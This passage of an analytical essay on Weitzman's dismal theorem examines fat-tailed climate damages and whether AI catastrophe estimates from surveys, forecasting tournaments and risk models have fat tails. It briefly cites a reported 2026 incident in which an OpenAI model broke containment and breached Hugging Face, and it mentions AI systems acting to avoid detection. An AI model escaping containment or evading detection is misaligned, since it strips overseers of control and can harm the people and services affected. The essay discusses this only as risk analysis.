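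In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) added a policy to his own model, assuming that a small cut in emissions raises future consumption by the same percentage in every outcome. The benefit at consumption level C is then proportional to C^(1−η), whereas the value of a guaranteed unit is proportional to C^(−η). With η = 2 and consumption at a thousandth of today's level, the benefit is 1,000 times what it is at today's consumption, rather than a million times, because a percentage gain is small when little consumption is left. But if η is greater than 1 and the tail is fat, the benefit still grows without limit.

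By then he called the infinite result "absurd", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide. He concluded that something was wrong with the model and suggested several causes, including the shape of the tail, the utility function and the possibility that the worst outcomes lie ever further in the future. He now presented the theorem as a cautionary tale. He thought that whether it matters in practice was an empirical question, and a very difficult one to answer.

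### Results from climate models

If tail dominance is strong, the average loss in simulations with randomly drawn inputs should keep rising as modellers add runs, because larger samples contain a few draws from further out in the tail.

In *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) ran the DICE model with climate sensitivity drawn from a lognormal distribution with a median of about 3°C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 10°C. They also varied the exponent in the damage function, normally 2, between 1 and 5. The averages barely changed between 1,000 and 500,000 draws. The lowest consumption per person in any year of the forecast averaged $6,590 in the smallest sample and $6,610 in the largest, about the same as the starting level.

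Those averages obscure disastrous outcomes under some combinations of climate sensitivity and damage exponent. With an exponent of 2 or 3, consumption never fell below its starting level, even at a climate sensitivity of 10°C. With an exponent of 4 or 5, it fell below that level when sensitivity was high, and the best policy was then to eliminate emissions within about 30 years, instead of the 200 years in the standard version of DICE. Researchers have studied climate sensitivity for decades, but there is much less evidence on the damage exponent. Ackerman and colleagues called their own distribution for it "arbitrary" and "fact-free".

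Dietz found a much greater risk of disaster when he used fat-tailed inputs in PAGE, the model behind the British government's Stern Review of 2006. He replaced the review's thin-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and the damage exponent with fat-tailed ones. The new distribution for climate sensitivity gave a 1 percent chance of a value above 14°C. He then ran the model 1,000 times up to the year 2200. Without controls on emissions, damage reached 100 percent of world consumption in 5.9 percent of the runs, compared with none under the review's original inputs. Damage includes a money value for losses such as health and ecosystems, so damage of 100 percent does not mean that people would have no goods left.

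A policy aimed at stabilising greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million cut the share of catastrophic runs from 5.9 to 1.3 percent. This partly answers the objection about policy, because the available policy does thin the tail in these runs. Some runs reached zero consumption, so Dietz had to cap the loss just below 100 percent, and the expected welfare cost was very sensitive to the exact cap. The discount rate still mattered under plausible assumptions, contrary to Weitzman's suggestion that the tail would make it secondary.

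Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran DICE, PAGE and a third model, FUND, 100,000 times each. They used the same statistical test on each model to estimate the Pareto exponent a for the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If a is below 1, this cost has no finite average. The table shows their maximum likelihood estimates for η = 1 and three rates of pure time preference, the yearly discount rate behind Weitzman's β. The PAGE and FUND estimates give extra weight to harm in poorer regions.

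| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

Only FUND has a tail fat enough for the theorem, and only at the lower discount rates. Anthoff and Tol traced the difference to how the models treat damage. DICE shrinks consumption by a percentage, so some always remains. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, which can reduce it to zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its standard inputs have upper and lower limits. The result therefore depends largely on choices that modellers made for other reasons.

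Anthoff and Tol also tested 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The exponent was between 1.0 and 1.3, and they could not rule out a value below 1. The estimates differ in their discount rates and other assumptions as well as in how they treat uncertainty about the climate, which weakens this evidence for the theorem.

Together, the simulations fit weak tail dominance better than strong tail dominance. Quiggin (2018) estimated in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less. Conte and Kelly describe similar results by In Chang Hwang, Richard Tol and colleagues, who capped climate sensitivity and then gradually widened its distribution. The best carbon tax rose, but by less with each step, even when the cap was very high.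 In 2013 Weitzman endorsed Dietz's summary that the economics of climate change depends heavily on extreme events, but also on other factors.

### Learning in time

Some critics, including Nordhaus, argued that society need not insure fully against the tail now, because it can watch the climate and change course if warming turns out to be severe. Weitzman called this "an article of faith". He noted that about 70 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit remains in the atmosphere after 10 years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years. Much of the warming may therefore be impossible to prevent by the time the danger is clear.

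David Kelly and Zhuo Tan tested the argument in 2015 with a model similar to DICE, in which the planner starts with a fat-tailed belief about climate sensitivity and learns from each year's temperature. As Conte and Kelly report, the best policy begins with deeper emissions cuts than it would under certainty. Learning then thins the tail considerably within a few decades, and the policy moves close to the one the planner would have chosen knowing climate sensitivity from the start. Hwang and colleagues found slower learning in a related model in 2017, but the planner could still correct course.

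Actual learning was even slower. Wagner and Zeckhauser observed in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that the likely range for climate sensitivity had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for more than 35 years. The IPCC's 2007 report had briefly raised only the lower end, to 2°C. The range narrowed in 2020, when Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from physical processes, recorded temperatures and ancient climates to estimate a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

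The new range leaves roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C, where Weitzman's Pareto curve gave about 11 percent. A Pareto curve fitted to the new figures, with the median still at 3°C, has an exponent of about 4.5 instead of 3 and puts the chance of 10°C or more at about 0.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent in Weitzman's example. The narrower range removes much of the probability that had worried Weitzman, and it came from combining independent lines of evidence, as Nordhaus had recommended. However, it does not prove that the tail is thin, and it does not measure the damage that a given temperature would cause.

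### Applying the argument to other risks

Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman thought this was exaggerated, and replied that other dangers would not make the tail risk of climate change matter less.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about the burden of proof. Nordhaus stressed that the theorem applies only if several special conditions all hold. Weitzman answered that gradual climate policies also rest on a strong assumption, that the tail is thin even after allowing for every doubt about the model. He argued that a policymaker who gives each view a 50 percent chance should lean towards the fat tail, because wrongly ignoring it could do far more harm. He compared this policymaker to a homeowner whose two equally credible advisers disagree about whether to buy fire insurance. The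 comparison works only if the insurance is affordable and pays out after a fire.

Anyone who applies the argument to another risk therefore has to show more than a frightening worst case. The fat tail must be in human welfare, not just in a physical or technical quantity that may not cause harm. It must be fat enough for the assumed η, and the analyst should report how the answer changes with the cap on the loss. If the probabilities come from several studies or experts, the analyst has to say how independent their evidence is. The proposed policy must make the worst outcomes less likely or less severe, by an amount that someone can at least roughly estimate. There must also be reason to think that waiting for better information would leave too little time to act.

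## Do estimates of AI catastrophe have fat tails?

Weitzman judged whether his theorem matters for a danger by how much people know about that danger from data (n) and theory (k). By that test, he thought the theorem mattered less for genetically modified crops and large asteroids than for climate change. For crops, k is high because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. He added that invasive "superweeds" had so far been a minor problem for farmers, and that breeders can insert genes that stop a crop from reproducing.

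For large asteroids, n is high because astronomers have data on orbits and past collisions. An impact so large that it occurs once in a hundred million years has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening within two centuries. Weitzman roughly estimated the chance of a climate cataclysm in the same period at 1 percent. He concluded that crop and asteroid disasters are extremely unlikely and that a climate disaster is "only" very unlikely, though he admitted the comparison was hardly conclusive.

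### Is AI a low-knowledge case?

In the theorem, each observation is an independent draw from a process with constant spread. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so an analyst must use other observations, such as smaller incidents. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions one in which an OpenAI model broke containment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. This incident shows that containment can fail but gives little information about how much harm a worse failure would do.

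Tests of AI models are more plentiful, but they go out of date. In a 2024 exercise at the research organisation RAND, teams playing the role of terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Today's models are far more capable, so that result is weak evidence about them. Weitzman thought that learning about extremes is hard even when the process that produces them stays the same, and much harder when it changes.

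Theory also supplies little k, because no accepted equation leads from an AI system's abilities to the harm it causes. Climate scientists, by contrast, can start from the energy the planet receives and loses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) considered a direct mapping from abilities to harm desirable but not feasible, because the links are too complex, so they asked experts instead.

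Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that AI is harder to assess than climate change because analysts cannot list what might go wrong. If a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Climate scientists can measure temperatures, sea levels and extinction rates. The worst AI events, however, may be ones that nobody has imagined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as being at an early stage compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries.

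The opposing argument is that experience already limits how large the danger could be. Many of the feared harms would come through familiar routes, such as cyberattacks and disease, for which records exist. Murray and colleagues estimate how often an attack succeeds without AI and how much it costs, then ask what AI adds. They also point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems that act on their users' behalf, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling.

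This evidence helps with misuse by criminals and terrorists, but much less with loss of control, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge has no baseline without AI. A low rate of incidents also doesn't limit how much harm a single incident can cause. In the insurance study, the largest losses per incident appear to be rising even as the rate of incidents falls.

### Uncertain probability and uncertain scale

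Only ignorance about the size of the loss fattens the tail. Much of the public argument about AI is instead about the probability of an all-or-nothing catastrophe with a fixed loss.

Suppose people give equal weight to a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe. The overall probability is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

Expected utility depends only on this average probability. Someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 1 and 20 percent should therefore pay as much to remove the risk as someone who is sure it is 10.5 percent. However far apart the estimates are, their average lies between the lowest and the highest, and the loss is still either zero or the full amount.

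Having little data can keep the estimated probability of catastrophe high, but it does not create a fat tail. Suppose people start by treating every annual probability of catastrophe as equally plausible, and then n years pass without one. The posterior predictive probability of a catastrophe in the next year is 1/(n + 2), which is 8.3 percent after 10 years and 1 percent after 98.

Uncertainty about the annual probability of catastrophe lowers the long-run risk if the average probability stays the same. If the chance of catastrophe is known to be 10.5 percent a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 33 percent. With equal weight on 1 percent and 20 percent a year, which also average 10.5 percent, the chance of surviving ten years is 51 percent, because survival is very likely if the low figure is right.

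Doubt about the size of the loss works differently. Suppose an AI incident has happened and the number of deaths follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail and a scale equal to its mean. The table compares three states of knowledge about that mean, all with the same overall mean of 10.5 million deaths. The calculations don't cap deaths at the world's population.

| Belief about the average death toll | Chance of more than 100 million deaths | Chance of more than 1 billion deaths |
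|---|---|---|
| Known to be 10.5 million | 0.007% | about 4 in 10^42 |
| Equally likely to be 1 million or 20 million | 0.34% | about 1 in 10^22 |
| Unknown, with no firm upper limit | 0.90% | about 1 in 9,300 |

The last row uses the kind of belief that Weitzman's theorem relies on, in which the weight on a large scale falls only as a power of that scale. Here the scale is the average, and doubling an already large average divides its weight by about eight. The chance of more than x million deaths is then (1 + x/10.5)^(−2), a fat tail with a Pareto exponent of 2.

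Uncertainty between two values of the scale makes large death tolls more likely but leaves the tail thin, because only the higher value matters for the largest tolls. The tail becomes fat when people cannot put a firm limit on the scale. Even then, a planner who counted every death equally would treat the three rows the same, since the expected number of deaths is the same. The fat tail affects the decision only if harm rises more than in proportion to deaths, as it does with lost consumption in Weitzman's model.

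### What surveys and tournaments measure

People who work on AI often give a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine these odds and that people disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

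Two recent surveys used more precise definitions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests).

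An older source, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The survey worded its question about extinction or something similar in four ways, and everyone who completed it answered two of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also older, describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views.

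| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with cost-effective precautions |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters, 35% for the public |
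| Same panel | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Median expert 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Human extinction or something similar | Median 5%, or 10% with one wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 22 participants | An existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% for the concerned group, 0.12% for the sceptics |

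Much of the spread in estimates comes from differences in the questions. Saeri and colleagues counted either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Axios left out that threshold when it summarized their result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The experts also gave 18 of the study's 24 risks a probability of at least 10 percent. Adding these probabilities would not give a valid total, because the same event could count under several risks.

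Most of the surveys report medians, but calculating expected utility requires the mean. Suppose five equally credible forecasters give 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean 17 percent. Nordhaus's objection to averaging percentiles does not apply, because averaging the probabilities of a single event correctly expresses doubt about which forecaster is right. A planner who used the median would ignore how high the highest estimates are.

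The higher estimate can dominate such an average, as it does for the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration. Giving equal weight to the concerned group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent produces an average of 10.06 percent. If the sceptics' figure were a hundred times lower, the average would still be about 10 percent. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight the concerned group deserves.

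Forecasters' past accuracy has not settled that question. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions have now been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the experts put it at 8.6 percent. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-term risk.

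So the disagreement is good evidence that n + k is low for the probability of catastrophe, because informed people with plenty of relevant data or an accepted theory would probably not differ by a factor of more than 150. The disagreement is not evidence of a fat tail, because the participants disagreed about how likely an outcome is, not about how bad it would be.

### Candidates for an unknown scale

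The number of deaths in an AI incident is the most obvious candidate for the kind of scale the theorem needs. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts put substantial weight on the middle levels as well as the top one, which Saeri and colleagues interpret as uncertainty about the size of the harm rather than whether it will occur. But the top level covers everything from just over a million deaths to extinction, so the responses can't be used to estimate the shape of the tail beyond a million.

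Comparing answers to questions with different thresholds gives a rough check on whether the estimates have fat tails. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 1 to 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. A single Pareto curve through those answers would have an exponent between 0.15 and 0.25, so each tenfold rise in the death toll would cut the probability by less than half. Weitzman's 2009 figures for extreme warming, 5 percent for more than 10°C and 1 percent for more than 20°C, imply an exponent of about 2.3.

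Estimates from forecasting tournaments give a different exponent. Saeri and colleagues report that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths put the probability at 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Pareto curves through those figures and their own estimate of 21.5 percent for a million deaths have exponents between 0.6 and 1.1.

Neither calculation is reliable, because the lower thresholds include financial losses and the tournaments used different questions and respondents. The risks may also not follow a single curve. Infrastructure failures might cause thousands of deaths and a loss of control might cause billions, with little probability of a toll in between. That pattern could produce the same survey answers without a power law, and the question would again be how likely the larger disaster is.

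Another candidate is the speed at which AI capabilities grow. In the 2026 panel, the median probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. But these are probabilities of crossing a fixed threshold, so uncertainty about speed averages into a single probability, just as uncertainty between 1 and 20 percent does. For instance, weighting the slow and rapid estimates for 2100 equally gives 6 percent.

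The panel's forecasts of cybercrime come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because faster AI progress increases the loss itself. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. The median forecast for rapid progress is about 1.5 times the one for slow progress, which is a substantial difference but far from an unlimited scale. The speed of progress would fatten the tail only if the forecasters could not say how much faster it might be than in the rapid scenario, and if losses kept rising with it.

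A third possibility is the number of systems that fail together. A flaw in one widely used model can affect every organisation that relies on it, and damage to a power grid can spread to transport and financial markets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the extremes. It bases this forecast on rising losses in individual incidents, not on an estimated Pareto exponent. The number of systems is also limited at any given time, though the limit rises as more organisations adopt the technology.

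### Attempts to build a loss distribution

A loss distribution gives the probability of every level of harm, so it would show whether the tail is fat. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, developed a six-step method for building one. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts and estimate the risk without AI. They select indicators of what AI models can do, such as scores on standard tests, and ask experts how each level of ability would change the parts of the scenario. Finally, a computer draws random values for every part thousands of times and combines them into a loss distribution.

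The basic calculation multiplies how often someone attempts an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage it does if it succeeds. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. The result is a claim such as "an X percent chance of more than $Y in annual damage". Murray and colleagues have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks. As a check, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with a long record of real attacks.

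The choice of scenarios may cut off part of the tail. Murray and colleagues combine categories of attackers, targets and methods into 560 possible scenarios, then narrow these down partly by how common each has been and how plausible it seems, although they add some novel ones. This is a sensible way to model ordinary cybercrime, but it can easily exclude a catastrophe without precedent. The simulated tail also depends on which curves the analysts fit to the experts' ranges, as the tail for climate sensitivity did.

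Carpenter and colleagues designed *Dark Speculation* to deal with the missing scenarios. They took the idea from a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In their version, one group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. In one, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people then use. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each event would occur and how much it would cost. The organisers add these estimates to those for events that have already happened, publish the total and begin another round.

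The mathematical model treats catastrophes as arriving at random at a constant average rate, each with a loss drawn from a distribution. The expected annual loss from one kind of event is its rate multiplied by its average loss. An analyst who does not use the process notices an imagined risk only with probability π, and so underestimates the expected loss by

(1 − π) × rate × average loss.

Suppose an event has a 1 in 200 chance each year and would cost $100 billion on average, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. With π = 0.2, the analyst misses $400 million of it. Carpenter and colleagues also prove that the process helps most in its early rounds, when the other analyst has had less time to learn. The paper gives no estimate of losses from AI, so it does not show whether those losses have a fat or thin tail.

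The model excludes the kind of tail that worried Weitzman. It requires losses to have a finite average and moments that come from a moment-generating function, a formula that summarises a distribution's average, variance and other moments. Weitzman calls a tail fat when this function is infinite. Carpenter and colleagues point out that related models can handle extreme losses, but their proofs use the restricted version.

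They also recognise that assuming independent events is unrealistic. Attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and an AI system acting to avoid detection might do things that people have not yet imagined. The underwriters have no real catastrophes to check their estimates against.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to guard against exaggeration as well as complacency. If the underwriters judge a vivid story about the end of the world almost impossible, it need not dominate the total. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a regulator who assigned an infinite loss to one imagined event might conclude that AI's risks outweigh any benefit. Their safeguard works only if the underwriters can distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. For extinction, the underwriters would have no more data than the forecasters, who disagree by a factor of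 more than 150.

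## Does a limit on the loss answer the argument?

The dismal theorem needs a utility function in which the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus illustrated the problem with an asteroid that might hit the Earth but that people could deflect for $10 trillion, about 15 percent of world output when he wrote in 2010. If η is 1 or more and an impact would reduce consumption to zero, the expected loss is infinite at any probability above zero. A society with this utility function would pay the $10 trillion whether the chance of an impact were 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, because societies do accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would cost too much.

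The asteroid either hits or misses, so the infinity in this example comes from the utility function, not from a fat tail. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the main criticisms of the theorem and found only those about utility convincing.

Infinite losses also conflict with the axioms of expected utility theory, the rules of consistent choice that the calculation relies on. One axiom implies that if someone prefers A to B, adding a small enough chance of something terrible to A will not reverse the preference. If the terrible outcome is infinitely bad, any chance of it will reverse the preference, however small. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, made the equivalent argument for infinitely good gambles and concluded that economists can either exclude fat-tailed distributions or use a utility function with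 limits. They explored the second option. The first would be hard to defend for a real danger, because excluding fat-tailed distributions does not remove the evidence for a fat tail.

The axioms require some lower limit on utility, but any finite limit satisfies them.

### Pindyck's cap

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed what a limit does in a very simple model. Today's consumption is 1, and T degrees of warming reduce it to

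C = 1/(1 + T).

Pindyck compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more. In the fat-tailed one, the chance of exceeding T is (1 + T)^(−4/3), a Pareto tail with a = 4/3. In the thin-tailed one, it is exp(−T/2). In his model, people lose 91 percent of their consumption at 10°C, compared with 19 percent in DICE, and an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)^η. With η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one.

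Pindyck then assumed that the value of an extra unit stops rising at some temperature H and stays at m(1 + H)^η, where the multiplier m allows for lost lives or lost future generations. With H = 15°C, m = 2 and η = 2, the cap is 2 × 16² = 512. The expected value is now finite under both distributions, and it can be higher under the thin-tailed one. This happens for any H up to nearly 10°C when m = 1, and up to about 6°C when m = 3. It happens because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely, with a 22 percent chance of more than 3°C against 16 percent under the fat-tailed one. He concluded that whether a tail is fat does not by itself determine how much to spend.

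His formulas also show how much this result depends on where the cap is set. The table uses η = 2 and m = 1.

| Value of an extra unit stops rising at | Consumption left | Expected value, fat tail | Expected value, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 1/6 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 1/11 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15°C | 1/16 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 100°C | 1/101 | 63 | 13 |
| 1,000°C | 1/1,001 | 298 | 13 |

The last two temperatures are physically impossible, but the consumption levels beside them are Weitzman's floors for λ = 100 and λ = 1,000. At those floors, the fat tail is far more worrying than the thin one. With m = 1, Pindyck's reversal therefore holds only if extra consumption stops becoming more valuable once consumption has fallen about 90 percent from today's level. That is hard to accept, because food is surely worth more to someone with a hundredth of today's consumption than to someone with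 a tenth.

Pindyck's own example does not support his further claim that, without a cap, the fat tail implies giving up close to 100 percent of output. With η = 2, the loss of utility depends on the average of 1/C, which is 3 under the thin tail and 4 under the fat one. People would therefore give up 67 percent of their consumption to remove all warming under the thin tail and 75 percent under the fat one, even though the fat tail makes the price of a guaranteed extra unit of consumption infinite.

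### A smoother limit

Weitzman's floor and Pindyck's cap both put a kink in the utility function. Millner instead used a smooth function that is common in finance, in which an extra unit at consumption c has a value proportional to

(ν + c/η)^(−η).

When ν = 0 this is the standard formula, and with any positive ν the value stays finite even at zero consumption. Millner calculated the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, using η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution for the logarithm of consumption. The price fell by a factor of about 100 million as ν rose from 0.001 to 1, and hardly changed above 1. He presented this as an answer to Weitzman's complaint that removing the infinity only replaces it with an arbitrarily large number.

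But ν also affects aversion to ordinary risks. When ν = 1 and η = 4, relative risk aversion at today's consumption is 1/(ν + 1/η) = 0.8, below the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gave for the usual estimates. With the same settings, an extra unit of consumption is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's consumption. Lowering ν to 0.25 raises today's risk aversion to 2, but the extra unit is still worth only 16 times as much to the person with nothing. Millner's function therefore limits the tail's influence by assuming that starving people have only a moderate need for extra consumption.

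Arrow and Priebsch show that, for any utility function, if relative risk aversion stays above some positive level as consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit. Keeping that value finite means assuming that people become less and less averse to proportional losses as they approach starvation.

### Whose fear of disaster counts?

A limit on each person's utility may not limit the utility of society as a whole. Millner gave an example in which everyone has the same consumption c, measured as a fraction of today's level, but people differ in their risk aversion, measured by φ. Suppose a person's utility is −(0.1 + c)^(−φ), which is finite even at c = 0, and the share of people with a given φ falls as exp(−φ). If consumption drops to 20 percent of today's level, a person's loss grows with φ as exp(1.2φ), faster than the share of people with that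 φ shrinks, so total welfare is minus infinity even though each person's loss is finite. In this example, the same happens whenever consumption falls below about 27 percent of today's level.

Nordhaus inferred from low spending on asteroid defence that societies put a modest value on avoiding catastrophe. Millner used the result to question this inference. A few officials make those spending decisions, and they are unlikely to include the most risk-averse people in the population.

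A real population has a most risk-averse member, so the infinity itself is not a serious worry. The infinity also depends on how the planner compares one person's utility with another's. If the planner rescales everyone's utility so that the difference between today's consumption and none counts as 1, the total cannot become infinite. The example still shows that someone has to decide how much weight to give very risk-averse people, and using a single utility function for society hides that decision.

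### What a society would pay

For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, Weitzman's utility function gives a simple formula for willingness to pay. With η = 2 and the utility of death set at zero, the utility of consuming C is

U(C) = 1 + λ − 1/C.

Utility today is U(1) = λ. If a catastrophe that kills everyone has probability p, expected utility is (1 − p)λ. A society that gives up a share w of its consumption to remove the risk has a utility of 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w). It is indifferent when the two are equal, which means that 1/(1 − w) = 1 + pλ, and so

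w = pλ / (1 + pλ).

The table gives w for four probabilities, two of which come from the surveys on AI. 0.12 percent is the sceptics' estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 5 percent is the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Probability of extinction | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.12% | 11% | 55% | 92% |
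| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

The 83 percent for a 0.5 percent risk and λ = 1,000 is Weitzman's own figure. No entry can exceed 100 percent, so the amount people would pay is no longer infinite. When pλ is small, however, w is roughly equal to pλ, so a tenfold disagreement about λ becomes a tenfold disagreement about how much to pay. When pλ is large, λ hardly matters because people would give up nearly everything whatever its value.

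Higher risk aversion lowers these figures if λ stays the same, because the sacrifice itself reduces welfare more. With η = 3, a 0.5 percent risk and λ = 1,000, society would pay 70 percent instead of 83 percent.

The formula also gives a sensible answer to the asteroid example. Paying 15 percent of output to deflect the asteroid is worthwhile if the chance of an impact is above about 1 in 570 with λ = 100, or 1 in 5,700 with λ = 1,000. Weitzman's figures imply a 1 in 500,000 chance of a very large impact, and at that chance λ would have to be at least 88,000 to justify the $10 trillion.

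Millner cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky which implies that, with bounded utility, sufficiently improbable events never change the ranking of two policies. He concludes that the dismal theorem therefore poses no problem for policy choices, even if the bound is extremely low. But the asteroid example shows that "sufficiently improbable" depends on the bound. A society deciding about the $10 trillion can ignore the large asteroid if λ is 1,000 but not if it is 100,000.

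Willingness to pay to avoid one risk is also a poor guide to a budget for many. Pindyck imagined twelve catastrophes, each of which people would give up 10 percent of output to avoid if it were the only one. Paying 10 percent for each would take 120 percent of output. In the formula, each risk has pλ = 1/9 and all twelve together have pλ of about 1.33, so people would give up 57 percent of output to remove them all.

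### How large should λ be for extinction?

Weitzman's figure of 100 for an individual comes from studies of people who faced a slightly higher risk of dying while everyone else survived. He gave no calculation for his figure of 1,000 for civilisation.

One reason to go higher than 100 is that people care about what happens after their own deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models individual mortality and human extinction separately. People gain some utility from knowing that their children will go on consuming, which partly makes up for the risk of their own death. Extinction removes this consolation. But the risk of extinction also makes people more impatient, because they would rather consume before the disaster. In the paper's model, acknowledging the risk therefore reduces the incentive to prevent it. For example, someone who expects humanity to die out soon from another cause has less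 reason to pay to prevent a particular catastrophe.

The number of people counted makes a much larger difference. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, first multiplies $5 million per life by the six billion people alive, for a total of $30 quadrillion. This uses the ordinary value of a life, so λ per person is unchanged. The study then values each year of life at $129,000 and multiplies by the population and the number of years the Earth has left. Each year adds $774 trillion, so this second total passes the first after 39 years.

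The result then depends on how much future years count. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth alongside the risk of extinction from AI, multiplies utility at each future date by the chance that humanity is still alive and by a discount factor. With a constant population and a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the whole future counts for as much as 100 years today, or 1,000 years if the rate is 0.1 percent. The table applies these weights to $129,000 per year of life, assuming that $5 million corresponds to λ = 100.

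| What the planner counts | λ | Would pay to remove a 0.5% risk | Would pay to remove a 1-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at $5 million each | 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| All future years, discounted at 1% a year | 258 | 56% | 0.03% |
| All future years, discounted at 0.1% a year | 2,580 | 93% | 0.3% |
| The next million years, without discounting | 2.58 million | over 99.9% | 72% |

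None of these figures includes the loss of culture or other species. The size of the loss also depends on whether humanity recovers. If a disaster kills most people but the survivors rebuild, the later generations in the table still exist, so the loss is much closer to the first row than to the last. A planner who gives extinction and a severe collapse the same λ ignores this difference.

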